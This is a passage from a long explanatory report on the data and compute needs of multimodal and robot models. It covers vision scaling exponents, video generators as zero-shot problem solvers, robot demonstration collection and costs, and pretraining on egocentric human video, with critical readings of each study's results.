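Compute is a bigger obstacle than the supply of video. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters does best with 20 billion text tokens and 20 billion visual tokens. The exponents then imply that a model with 1 trillion parameters would need about 48 trillion text tokens and about 2,500 trillion visual tokens. The world's stock of video would supply more than ten times that many visual tokens, at one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame. But training on 2,500 trillion tokens would take about 1.5 × 10^28 operations, or 30 times the estimated training compute for Grok 4.

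Mixture-of-experts models reduce this imbalance. In a dense model, every token passes through the same parameters. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. One of Tong and colleagues' models had 13.5 billion parameters and used 1.5 billion for each token. They let the router learn how to divide the experts, and it assigned more to text than to images. Largely the same experts handled both image generation and image understanding.

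Language benefits especially from many parameters. A mixture-of-experts model has many but uses only some of them for each token, so more of any additional compute can go into text. The data exponent for language rose to 0.59, while vision's barely changed, at 0.64. By the same calculation, the ratio of visual data to text would rise only about 5-fold at 100 billion active parameters and 10-fold at 1 trillion.

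The design also improved language performance. At 10^21 operations, the multimodal mixture-of-experts model had a perplexity of 12.3 on web pages, compared with 13.3 for the dense one. A text-only mixture-of-experts model reached 12.0, so combining the two kinds of data still made the model somewhat worse at predicting text.

### Disagreement over the exponents

Small changes in the exponents have large effects at this distance. If the dense exponent for vision were 0.60 instead of 0.63, the 51-fold increase would shrink to 13-fold. Other groups' estimates differ by much more than that:

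| Experiment | Data exponent, text | Data exponent, visual data | What the visual loss measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, dense | 0.53 | 0.63 | Restoring noisy images |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture of experts | 0.59 | 0.64 | Restoring noisy images |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.50 | Predicting image tokens and captions |
| Chen and colleagues, with a visual encoder | 0.58 | 0.54 | Predicting text that accompanies images |
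| Chen and colleagues, without one | 0.57 | 0.43 | Predicting text that accompanies images |
| Wu and colleagues, the earlier study | 0.35 | 0.31 to 0.38 | Predicting text that accompanies images |

Only Tong and colleagues found that vision clearly needs more data than language. The results probably differ partly because the experiments measure different skills. Generating an image requires the model to learn textures, shapes and lighting, while answering a question about it may require only a few facts. The experiments also use different types of image token and different ways of counting parameters. Forecasts that visual models will need many times more data than language models therefore depend on one study and one definition of visual learning.

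### Learning directly from pixels

Tong and colleagues trained their main model from scratch, but it received images through a visual encoder, a separate network already trained on a large collection of images and captions. Some of the model's visual ability therefore came from data outside the experiment.

Chen and colleagues, at Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, compared models with and without such an encoder. Removing it made almost no difference to results on text. On image-text data, the models without an encoder needed more compute to reach the same loss, but they improved faster as compute grew. Chen and colleagues extended the fitted curves to predict that the two designs will reach the same loss at about 6 × 10^21 operations, or twice that if each model trains on five times the usual number of tokens. Both figures are far below the compute that leading developers use.

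The prediction varies by subject. Models without an encoder should catch up first on science problems and charts, which mostly require reasoning about symbols. They would take much longer to catch up on photographs, screenshots and printed text in images, because these require finer perception.

These models' loss on image-text data fell in an unusual way, slowly at first and then sharply. Around the time of the sharp drop, the share of attention that one middle layer gave to the image rose from 22% to 65%. Chen and colleagues think this happened because training rewarded only word prediction, so the model learned nothing from an image until it began using the image to predict words.

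That limits how much this design can relieve a shortage of text, because every image needs words to go with it. Unlabelled video can contribute only if the model also predicts images, as models do in Tong and colleagues' experiments and in video generators.

### Visual problem solving by video generators

Language models became general tools when people found that a written instruction could replace training for a particular task. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether this was also true of Veo 3, a video generator made by their employer, Google DeepMind. They gave it a first frame and a written instruction, and it generated an eight-second video. To solve a maze, for example, it had to show a red circle sliding along the path to a green one without crossing a wall.

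Researchers examined more than 18,000 videos, covering 62 kinds of task in a broad survey and seven in detailed measurements. Veo 3 could outline objects, remove backgrounds, show which objects float and complete symmetrical patterns without being trained for these tasks. In mazes on a 5-by-5 grid, it found a valid route within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had released about three months before Veo 3.

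*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) describes similar results in medicine, where video generators outlined organs in CT scans and forecast how later scans would look.

Success within ten attempts is a generous measure, because a model that reaches 78% this way might succeed on as few as one attempt in seven. A user would also need some way to recognize the successful attempt. Specialized software still did better on standard vision tasks. In edge detection, Veo 3 scored 0.77 with ten attempts, while the best dedicated model scored 0.90. Results also depended heavily on wording. On one type of symmetry puzzle, the gap between the best and worst instructions was 64 percentage points.

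It is also hard to tell how much of the problem solving happens in the video model. In Google's service, a language model rewrites each instruction first, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They checked that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone. However, it beat Veo 3 on small mazes when it received them as text, and Veo 3 did better only on larger ones.

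Some of Veo 3's failures were systematic. In visual analogies, the model must apply a change shown in one object to another. Veo 3 handled changes of colour and size, but scored below the 33% expected from guessing on reflections and rotations. It also failed to show how to fold laundry or move a sofa between rooms through a small door.

Veo 3 dates from 2025, and newer generators may do better on such tests. But *WorldReasonBench* (2026) cites analyses in which even strong video models made errors about gravity, cause and effect, and whether hidden objects still exist. It also warns that automated judges often reward videos for looking plausible and miss mistakes in the intermediate steps, so their scores can overstate how well a generator understands what it shows.

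## Experiments with recorded robot demonstrations

Demonstrations are the most direct way to teach a robot to move, because they record actions as well as images. Imitation learning uses these recordings to train a model to predict the demonstrator's next movement from the images at each moment.

### How people record demonstrations

In teleoperation, a person steers the robot. Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot* that recordings made this way closely match what the robot can do, because the robot made the movements. But every operator needs a robot and often can't feel what it is touching. The movements are clumsy, and only some of the recordings are good enough for training.

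People can record demonstrations without a robot by doing the task with a handheld gripper that resembles the robot's and has a camera attached. Software then works out the gripper's path from the changing camera view. According to Trossen Robotics, this produces video from the wrist along with the gripper's position, angle and opening at each moment. A robot with a similar gripper can follow the same path, so the embodiment gap is much smaller than with video of bare hands.

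The best-known design is the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI). According to AgileX's *What Is UMI?*, a person using one recorded in an hour 111 demonstrations of arranging a cup, over three times as many as by teleoperation. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) could use about 90% of their UMI recordings. The software lost track of the gripper in front of blank walls and when a large object filled the view, so the researchers avoided tasks like opening drawers.

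The American company Generalist AI uses a wearable version of the gripper. The Daily Upside's *Can $2 Billion Startup Generalist AI Solve the Robot Training Conundrum?* reports that the company has sent thousands of them to people around the world, who wear them while doing simple tasks such as opening bags of chips. Many of the largest datasets for training robots therefore contain few recordings of robots.

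### What an hour contains and costs

For *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) recorded a small robot arm picking up a ball and dropping it in a basket. Two cameras each took 30 frames a second, and the computer logged the positions of six joints and the commands sent to them at the same rate. An hour of recording contains 216,000 images and 108,000 sets of commands. The demonstrations averaged about 18 seconds, so an hour holds about 200 of them.

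Recording an hour of data takes more than an hour of work, because someone has to reset the scene after each attempt. *How Much Does Robot Data Collection Cost in 2026?*, published by the robotics equipment supplier SVRC, estimates that a practised operator earns $25 to $50 an hour and produces 30 to 60 usable demonstrations in that time. It puts the labour cost of 500 demonstrations, including supervision and quality checks, at $800 to $1,200. If each demonstration lasts 18 seconds, an operator who records 40 an hour needs five hours to produce one hour of data. The $22 billion estimate for closing the 100,000-year gap is based on one hour of work for each hour of data, so for tasks this short the cost would be about five times as high.

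Equipment adds to the cost of teleoperation. SVRC's *Cost of Building a Teleoperation Rig* (2026) puts the parts for a common two-armed system at $20,000 to $25,000. Handheld grippers avoid most of this expense, which is a major reason collections have grown so quickly.

### More places or more repetitions

Lin and colleagues tested which kind of additional data helps a robot most. They recorded each of two tasks, pouring from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad, in 32 places with different objects in each. People made 120 demonstrations per place. The researchers then trained a separate model on each of many subsets of the data.

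The researchers tested every model in eight new places with new objects, for a total of 40 trials. Testers scored each step of the task from 0 to 3 without knowing which model was controlling the arm, and the researchers converted the totals to a scale from 0 to 1. The bottle stayed capped, so the robot never poured any water.

The value of variety is clearest when the total number of demonstrations is held at about 450:

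| Places in the training data | Demonstrations per place | Score, pouring | Score, placing the mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 114 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 57 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 28 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Extra demonstrations of the same scenes soon stopped helping. In a related test with 16 places and 64 sets of objects, the pouring score was 0.78 with 400 demonstrations and 0.73 with 6,400.

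With all the demonstrations from each place, the shortfall from a perfect score followed these power laws, where x is the number of places, each with its own objects:

Pouring: 1 − score = 1.068 × x^(−0.579)

Placing the mouse: 1 − score = 1.263 × x^(−0.683)

Doubling the number of places therefore cut the shortfall by 33% for pouring and 38% for the mouse. At that rate, reaching a score of 0.99 would take about 3,200 places for pouring and 1,200 for the mouse. These figures are rough because each fit uses only six points, none above 32 places.

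Lin and colleagues recommend recording 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places. Following this advice, four people collected the data for two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, in one afternoon. In new places, the robot succeeded in 87.5% of the towel trials and 90% of the charger trials.

These models also depended on data from outside robotics, because the part that processes images had already been trained on a large image collection. When the researchers replaced it with an untrained version, the pouring score fell from 0.90 to 0.03. Each model learned only one task, so the laws don't show how many tasks a general-purpose robot would have to practise.

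### Generalist AI's two models

Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* extended this work in November 2025 to many tasks and 270,000 hours of recordings. The company pretrained models on different amounts of data, then trained each one further on 16 sets of tasks, including building with Lego and packing fast food. More pretraining data lowered the error on all 16. For a given task, the error followed

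L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

where L is the error in predicting the next movement, D is the number of recordings used in pretraining, and D_c and α are fitted constants. Unlike the law of Hoffmann and colleagues for text, this one has no minimum error. People do the same task in different ways, so even a perfect model would make some errors, and the curve must eventually flatten. That makes the company's use of the formula to predict results for 1 billion recordings questionable.

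More pretraining also raised success rates on real robots in blind comparisons, even when the models received only 5.6 hours of task-specific data. But the best results, up to 99%, came from models that also used more than 550 hours of such data.

GEN-1 followed in April 2026, with over 500,000 hours of pretraining data from wearable devices and none from robots. Generalist AI demonstrated it on six tasks: sorting car parts into kits, folding T-shirts, servicing robot vacuum cleaners, packing blocks, folding boxes and packing phones. Each result required about one hour of robot data. The company published comparisons with the earlier model for three of the tasks:

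| Task | GEN-0 design, no pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence that pretraining helps, because both columns describe the same kind of model. The rise from 64% to 99% is much harder to attribute to data, because Generalist AI also increased computing power, improved its pretraining and post-training methods, added reinforcement learning and human guidance, and changed how the model runs on the robot. Failures fell 36-fold while the dataset less than doubled. Under the scaling laws of Lin and colleagues, that much growth in the number of places would cut the shortfall by only about a third.

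The company says some other tasks it tried did not reach a 99% success rate. Even that rate may be too low for some jobs. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so at full speed a 1% failure rate would mean three failed boxes an hour.

The amount of data needed for each new task is still falling. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a newer model that can copy a short, simple task from a single example without further training. gmagazine reports an average success rate of 59% on ten tasks, rising to 83% after brief training on five minutes of data per task.

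### Xiaomi's tests in unfamiliar rooms

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) tests the effect of more data more cleanly. The Chinese company Xiaomi collected over 100,000 hours of recordings with UMI grippers in homes, shops, factories, offices and outdoor spaces. A vision-language model described what changed in each short clip, taking about two weeks to process the whole collection. After pretraining the robot model, Xiaomi trained it on about 10,000 hours of additional data, mostly from real robots, to adapt it to their bodies and to ordinary instructions.

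To limit computing costs, Xiaomi used a subset of about 20,000 hours to measure the effect of the amount of data. It pretrained copies of a 5-billion-parameter model on different shares of this subset, then gave them all the same training on robot data. The robots had to store shoes, pack a bag, organize a table and tidy a sofa. They had been trained on these tasks, but the rooms and objects were new.

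| Hours of pretraining data | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

From 2,500 hours onward, each doubling of the data cut failures by about 19%. If that trend continued, 100,000 hours would give a success rate of about 85%, and reaching 95% would take about 4 million hours. These projections are based on only three data points and one model size.

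Xiaomi concluded that the amount of data is the main bottleneck, because prediction error depended more on it than on model size. The robot trials support this less clearly. Doubling the model's size to 10 billion parameters raised the success rate from 75% to 79%, which cut failures by 16%, almost as much as doubling the data did.

Pretraining also reduced the data needed for new tasks. Xiaomi trained its model on 36 hours of recordings covering four new tasks: packing a phone, loading laundry, refilling a printer and packing a box. The model succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with 40% for π0.5, an earlier model from the American company Physical Intelligence. For its previous model, Xiaomi had collected 338 hours of teleoperation for taking Lego apart and 400 hours for folding towels, according to *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026). The tasks differ, so the reduction in data is hard to measure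 exactly.

Combining skills is still difficult. In simulated kitchens, Xiaomi's model completed 80% of simple tasks and 57% of longer ones that it had trained on, but only 32% of longer tasks that combined its skills in new ways.

### When data from other robots hurts

Generalist AI and Xiaomi pretrained mostly on recordings from a single type of device. Many researchers instead combine existing datasets from different robots. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, found that adding more of these datasets can make a model worse.

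They began with a selection of public robot data and added other sources one at a time. After pretraining, they gave each model a few demonstrations of the test tasks in two simulators, with these average success rates:

| Pretraining data | LIBERO | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 45.1% |
| Public robot data | 77.3% | 54.7% |
| Plus other real robots | 73.8% | 48.8% |
| Plus simulated robots | 72.1% | 49.6% |
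| Plus recordings of joint movements | 75.1% | 50.0% |

The LIBERO figures come from models whose image and language component stayed fixed during the final training. Adjusting that component too raised all the scores but gave a similar pattern. In blind trials on a real arm, every pretrained model clearly beat the one without pretraining, but adding simulated data to a smaller, better selection of pretraining data made results worse on three of the four tasks.

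Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to interference between robots, but dilution may also have contributed. Their training run processed about 61 million samples, while the full mixture contained 180 million, so each added source meant less training on the useful public data. A longer run might have reversed some of the decline.

Robots differ in their joints, cameras, control delays and speed, so the same command can produce different movements. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) adds that operators differ in skill, so large collections contain many poor demonstrations. The paper also suggests that robots could learn from one another's data if training can pick out the parts that transfer.

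One way to make data from different robots more compatible is to describe every movement relative to the gripper. Unlike a movement along the room's axes, "five centimetres forward from where the gripper is now" means the same thing for two robots facing in different directions. In RoboCasa, pretraining raised success by 4.9 points with gripper-relative movements and by 2.5 points with the equivalent room-based description. Tests on the real arm showed no clear difference between the two. Xiaomi also aligned its gripper directions across devices.

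The training objective also matters. *VLAFlow* (2026) found that training on about 5,000 hours of mixed robot data could make a model worse if it learned only the movements. Adding descriptions in words and predictions of how the scene would change reduced the problem, probably because a description like "the cup is now on the shelf" applies to any robot, however its joints moved.

### Prediction error and finished tasks

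Action-prediction error measures how far a model's movements differ from a person's in demonstrations left out of its training. It is easy to calculate, and a falling error shows that the model is learning to imitate people in the situations the demonstrators encountered. But it does not measure how small mistakes compound when the robot acts on its own. It also weights all moments equally, even though a deviation of a few millimetres that is harmless in mid-air can ruin an attempt to plug in a charger.

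Cowling compared this error with the results of 930 trials on a real arm, using four kinds of model trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations. Within each kind, models with lower error tended to succeed more often, but the error predicted success no better than the number of training demonstrations did. The error was misleading for comparing different kinds of model. The model with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials, though its error was measured over a shorter stretch of future movement than the others', which made the model look better.

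In 96% of its trials, that model never moved the arm. The demonstrations began with a pause before the person started, so the model had apparently learned to stay still. The error could not reveal this because the person eventually moved in every test recording. After Cowling removed the pauses from the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70.

The error was more useful once the arm had started moving. SmolVLA and π0.5 had nearly equal errors when measured over the same stretch of time. In trials where the arm moved, SmolVLA succeeded 71% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 73% of the time. Over all trials, SmolVLA succeeded only 38% of the time, because it often failed to start moving the arm.

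Lin and colleagues also got mixed results. In one experiment, the error fell steadily as robot scores rose. In another, a training method that used fewer resources gave a lower error than full training (0.0049 compared with 0.0060) but a worse score on the robot (0.72 compared with 0.90). Generalist AI's power law is therefore good evidence that more data improves imitation, but it can't predict how often a robot will finish a job.

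### Whether data still limits robotics

When Generalist AI announced GEN-0, it said that robotics is "no longer limited by data". The company was adding over 10,000 hours of recordings a week. Its models with 1 billion parameters had stopped improving while those with 6 and 7 billion continued to learn, so the small models were limited more by their size than by data.

For the larger models, the company's own results contradict the statement, since more data still improved every task. Generalist AI nearly doubled its dataset over the next five months, and in July 2026 Xiaomi named data as the main bottleneck. It is more convincing to claim only that a robotics company no longer needs a robot for every hour of data, so it can buy far more recordings than before.

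More hours of recordings do not guarantee useful variety, and Generalist AI found that quality and diversity matter more than volume. In one comparison, training on a mixture of two kinds of recordings from the same supplier gave a prediction error about 3% higher than training on either kind alone, although the mixture did better on a second measure. If the company collected 10,000 hours a week, it would need almost seven more years to reach the 4 million hours suggested by Xiaomi's trend. Faster collection, better methods or larger models could shorten that time, and so could human video if it can replace some of the recordings.

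## Experiments with video of people at work

A company that needs millions of hours of training data could film people doing ordinary work, without any robot or operator. Most experiments use egocentric video, recorded by a camera on the head or in the glasses of the person doing the task. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes one collection for which 14,228 factory workers recorded 100,405 hours this way. All public collections of robot recordings total about 20,000 hours. But video of people contains no robot commands, so researchers have to estimate from it what a robot should have done.

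### Turning video into robot data

*HuRo* (Jeong, Joo and colleagues, 2026) describes the conversion in detail. Software finds the hands in each frame and estimates the positions of the wrists and fingers in three dimensions. A still hand appears to move when the camera wearer turns their head, so another program works out how the camera moved, using only the parts of the picture without hands. Combining the hand positions with the camera's movement gives the path of each hand through the room. A vision-language model then writes an instruction for each short clip and discards clips in which nobody handles an object.

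The next step, retargeting, converts the hand's path into movements the robot could make. A program searches for joint angles that bring the robot's fingertips close to where the person's were, while keeping the motion smooth. For a robot with simple grippers, researchers usually keep only the wrist's position and rotation and a number from 0 to 1 for how far the hand is open. If a person's thumb and index finger are 1 cm apart when closed and 9 cm apart when open, a gap of 5 cm becomes 0.5. The model trains first on these estimated movements and then on a smaller number of real robot demonstrations, which adapt it to the robot's body.

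Part of the embodiment gap is visual, because the robot's camera shows metal arms where the video shows human ones. Jeong and colleagues erased the people's arms and painted in a computer-generated robot making the same movements. Pretraining on about 1,300 hours of this altered video raised average completion of four real tasks from 51.5% to 80.3%. Without the painted robot, the model did just as well in familiar conditions but scored 55.7% instead of 72.2% when objects were in new places or looked different.

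The software in *SALA* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) learned a compact code for the change between two video frames, without tracking hands. It used written descriptions such as "grasp the cup" to give similar human and robot actions similar codes. With the same robot demonstrations, adding more video of people doing the test tasks raised the success rate on a real robot from 53.75% to 72.5%.

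### EgoScale

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, February 2026) reported the first large test on robot hands with fingers. The team at NVIDIA pretrained a VLA on 20,854 hours of egocentric video from homes, shops, workshops and factories. Each of the robot's hands had 22 controllable joints, and the team mapped the motion of every human finger onto them. Most of the hand positions were noisy software estimates, but 829 hours recorded with Apple Vision Pro headsets had more accurate tracking.

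The researchers tested how the amount of pretraining video affected performance on five tasks: rolling up a shirt, sorting single cards from a deck, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps and transferring liquid with a syringe. After pretraining, each model received 20 to 100 robot demonstrations per task. The average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000, or about 0.09 for each doubling. Some of the increase may be because the models trained on 1,000 or 2,000 hours began to overfit.

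The error in predicting people's hand movements followed a log-linear law, which means that it fell by the same amount each time the data doubled:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The fit has an R² of 0.9983, where 1 would mean that every point lay exactly on the line, but it uses only five points. The paper defines D as the number of hours, which would make the error negative above about 3,000 hours, so D is probably in thousands of hours. Even then, the line must flatten at some point, because the error can't fall below zero.

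Zheng and colleagues added a training stage between pretraining and the final tasks to connect human movements to the robot's cameras and controls. It used 50 hours of recordings of people and 4 hours of recordings of a teleoperated robot doing 344 similar tabletop tasks, with matching cameras and motion-sensing gloves. The rise from 0.30 to 0.71 came without this stage, so the larger body of video caused it.

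The four hours mattered most when robot demonstrations were scarce. With a single robot demonstration for each shirt or type of bottle, the full method folded shirts successfully 88% of the time and unscrewed bottles 55% of the time. Models that skipped either the large-scale pretraining or the aligned stage failed. These tests also used 100 new human demonstrations for each shirt or bottle type, so people still had to perform each new task many times.

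Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) studied the embodiment gap in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* and found that a VLA began to benefit from human video only after it had trained on enough different scenes, tasks and robot bodies. EgoScale shows that varied robot data is not always necessary if human video is plentiful and software converts it into robot movements.

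### Dyna-2 and a million hours

The American company Dyna Robotics announced Dyna-2, a world action model, in August 2026. It pretrained the model on about 50 times as much human video as EgoScale used, and on no robot recordings. The company called its result the "first true scaling law in robotics powered entirely by human data", although EgoScale had reported a similar law six months earlier. Dyna Robotics trained versions on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million hours of video, with each larger set containing the smaller ones. It then trained each version on robot data for 14 tasks.

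topicqueue, in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, gives the average scores and singles out one task, turning a key in a lockbox. If the average weights all 14 tasks equally, the scores for the other 13 follow:

| Hours of human video | All 14 tasks | Lockbox key | Other 13 tasks, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 0% | 22% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 0% | 30% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 0% | 48% |
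| 1 million | 53% | 90% | 50% |

On that assumption, most of the gain from the last 900,000 hours came from one task. The other 13 tasks improved by about 18 points between 10,000 and 100,000 hours, but by only about 2 points after that. This could be the start of a plateau or noise in a small set of tests. Dyna Robotics designed, ran and scored the tests itself, and it has not released the model.

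The Chinese company JD also reported that scores kept rising with more human video, up to about 53,000 hours. That is within the range where Dyna-2 was still improving quickly.

### Small changes in error and large changes in success

gmagazine reports that Dyna-2 followed a scaling law on human video, and that the law carried over to data from robots the model had never seen. Even a very shallow law of this kind would be compatible with a large rise in task scores. Suppose that prediction error were proportional to the number of hours raised to the power −0.018. Ten times the data would multiply the error by 10^(−0.018), or 0.96, a cut of about 4%. A thousandfold increase would cut it by only 12%. Over a thousandfold increase in video, Dyna-2's average task score rose from 20% to 53%.

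Both could happen together because part of the error is unavoidable, as with recorded demonstrations. If 85% of the error at 1,000 hours were unavoidable, a 12% fall in total error would remove four fifths of the error that a better model could avoid.

Success also depends on getting many movements right in a row. A robot that gets each step right 85% of the time finishes a ten-step job in 20% of attempts, compared with 54% if it gets each step right 94% of the time. Some steps, such as fitting a key into a lock, also succeed only above a sharp threshold of accuracy, so accuracy can improve for a long time before the score rises. That could explain how the lockbox score went from 0% to 90% in a single jump.

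How much prediction error falls is therefore a poor guide to how useful more video will be. Dyna Robotics describes a path to 10 million hours of video. The effect of that much video on task success could range from negligible to large, depending on which tasks are close to a threshold.

### Adding human video to a fixed amount of robot data

Companies that already have robot recordings need to know how much human video would add to them. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, tested this with about 350 hours of robot data, some from a real robot with two hands and some from simulated kitchens. They pretrained a VLA and a WAM on this data together with between 1% and 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours of human video. Every version trained on the same number of robot samples. A hundredfold increase in human video had these effects:

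| | VLA | WAM |
|---|---|---|
| Error in wrist position, real robot | −20.2% | −18.8% |
| Error in wrist position, simulated kitchens | −14.6% | −9.6% |
| Task success in simulated kitchens | 38.3% to 43.8% | 39.6% to 45.4% |

The errors are averages of squared distances, so a fall of 20% means that the typical distance from the correct position fell by only about 11%. More human video helped the models learn where to move the hand, but errors in wrist rotation and finger position did not fall consistently.

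The gains in task success are also small. Each version made 240 attempts, and the VLA's successes rose from 92 to 105, a difference chance could easily produce. The WAM gained about as much, which makes a real effect more likely.

Several differences explain why this result is weaker than EgoScale's. *EgoStudy* used less human video in total than the 2,000 hours in EgoScale's second-smallest dataset, and EgoScale's robots also performed poorly with the smallest datasets. All of the models in *EgoStudy* had already trained on recordings from the robots in the test, so they had less left to learn from human video. EgoScale gave credit for partial completion, while *EgoStudy* counted only finished tasks.

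How the software represents finger motion may matter too. Yuan and colleagues trained their models to predict fingertip positions. When Zheng and colleagues tried this instead of predicting joint angles, results were inconsistent, because a small error in a fingertip's position could produce an implausible hand posture. Leaving the fingers out worked worst, so finger motion in human video is useful if the software represents it well.

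A larger experiment of the same type had a clearer result. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on 14,600 hours of robot recordings and tested it on 20 real tasks without further training. The model succeeded in 20.0% of attempts, and adding 45,900 hours of human video raised this to 30.5%. Human video can therefore help even when robot data is fairly plentiful, although the robot still failed in more than two thirds of attempts.

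### Gains in unfamiliar scenes

The main experiments in *Open-HumanWAM* used no robot data in pretraining. Ma and colleagues pretrained WAMs on 100 to 50,000 hours of human video, then gave each one 50 demonstrations of each of 50 tasks in a simulator. All the demonstrations took place in the same plain scene with fixed lighting. In that scene, the models succeeded 87% to 89% of the time whether they had trained on human video or not. Their results in altered scenes were very different:

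| Hours of human video | New backgrounds and table surfaces | Clutter, lighting and table height changed too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 | 73.2% | 42.9% |

Between 100 and 50,000 hours, each tenfold increase in video added about 9 points in the easier test and 8 in the harder one. At that rate, reaching 90% in the harder test would take almost a million times as much video, far more than anyone could collect. Other changes raised scores faster. A model pretrained on the same 50,000 hours reached 68.9% with wrist cameras, an extra stage of training on human data and longer training on the robot demonstrations. A related model with a different design, which was also pretrained on robot recordings, reached 84.6%.

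The same pattern appeared on a real robot stacking cups, folding towels, using a drawer and tidying a desk. Human video raised success from 23 to 35 out of 40 attempts in familiar conditions, and from 1 to 27 out of 40 with a different tablecloth or lighting. Homes and workplaces vary in these ways, so this progress is commercially important even where the robot learns no new task.

Human video also replaced some robot data. After pretraining on 5,000 hours of human video, an earlier version of the model succeeded more often against new backgrounds with 5 robot demonstrations per task than it did with 50 without that pretraining. A tenfold reduction in demonstrations would be valuable to a company with hundreds of tasks to teach.

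More varied data gave better results, as it did with recorded demonstrations. Ma and colleagues built two series of increasingly large datasets, both ending with the same 5,000 hours of video. The 100-hour set covered 62 tasks in the first series and 2,288 in the second. Results improved more steeply with added hours in the first series because models trained on its small sets, which covered few tasks, performed worse.

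To be useful for training, video has to show hands clearly enough for software to track them. When Ma and colleagues pretrained a model on 1,000 hours of video without the estimated hand movements, its success rate against new backgrounds stayed near 13% however long they trained it. Adding hand movements for about half of the footage raised the rate to 34.8%. Of 90,000 hours of internet footage that already came with motion estimates, only 45% passed their checks for visible hands, steady tracking and active work. Useful video is therefore much scarcer than video in general, although it is still far more plentiful than robot recordings.

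### Human video against the same amount of robot data

Three experiments compared pretraining on human video with pretraining on an equal amount of robot data. Human video did better in all of them:

| Experiment | Measure | Human video | Robot data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HumanScale*, 5,000 hours | Prediction error on new tasks (lower is better) | 0.0204 | 0.0254 |
| *Open-HumanWAM*, 5,000 hours | Success in simulation, new backgrounds | 52.3% | 45.6% |
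| *Open-HumanWAM*, 5,000 hours | Success in simulation, everything changed | 27.6% | 22.4% |
| *Learning from Failure* | Success on a real robot | 85.3% | 61.3% |

The abstract of *HumanScale* reports much larger gains in success on a real robot, of 52.5 and 90 percentage points, but these compare pretraining on human video with no robotics pretraining. Ma and colleagues did not test the model pretrained on robot data in those trials, so their direct comparison of human video and robot data rests on prediction error. On tasks that the models had practised, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.0067 for human video and 0.0071 for robot data.

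*Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest difference in success. The robot in this study improved by analysing its own failed attempts. One model chose movements, another predicted their results, and a third evaluated whether those results were closer to success. The researchers pretrained one version of all three models on human video and another on DROID, the large robot dataset. They tested each version in 75 trials across five tasks, such as putting away socks and using a microwave. The version pretrained on human video succeeded 64 times, and the DROID version succeeded 46 times.

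In a mixed version, the researchers kept the movement model trained on robot data and replaced only the other two, which raised success from 61.3% to 69.3%. Replacing the movement model as well added another 16 points. Human video therefore helped with both learning how to move and learning what a movement will do to an object.

These results do not show that human movements are better training data than robot movements in general. Chen and colleagues note that their two datasets also differed in camera viewpoint and in the tasks people performed, and they did not separate these effects. The human videos contained many household objects like those in the tests. People also work faster than teleoperated robots. In one of the *HumanScale* datasets, 100 hours of human video contained about 45,000 separate movements, while 100 hours of robot data contained about 8,000. A comparison at equal hours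 therefore includes over five times as many human movements as robot movements.

Hours may still be the right unit for a company deciding what data to buy, since they largely determine the cost. Human video has so far outperformed teleoperation, but none of the three experiments compared it with the large collections from handheld grippers, which are also varied and record the path of the hand more accurately.

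### Missing force and touch

Video of a hand, like video of a robot's gripper, shows where the fingers stop but not how hard they squeeze. It also doesn't show the first small slip of an object against the skin, which prompts a person to tighten their grip. Retargeting can't restore this information because it uses only the hand's positions.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of Roomba vacuum cleaners, made the lack of touch data the centre of a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors in the skin of the palm and fingers, and people become very clumsy when their fingertips are numb. Brooks argued that learning from large datasets worked for speech, images and text because engineers already had good ways to capture and store those signals, and that they have nothing comparable for touch. If he is right,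 more video will not produce dexterity, because video does not record touch.

*EgoStudy* gives this argument some support, since a hundredfold increase in human video did not consistently improve the prediction of finger positions. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the tracking is too inaccurate to capture fine motion, and that human and robot hands need different adjustments to keep hold of an object. Some of EgoScale's failures also involved contact, such as losing hold of a bottle after removing its cap. Dyna-2 and Open-HumanWAM avoid much of the problem by representing the hand as only a wrist and a grip.

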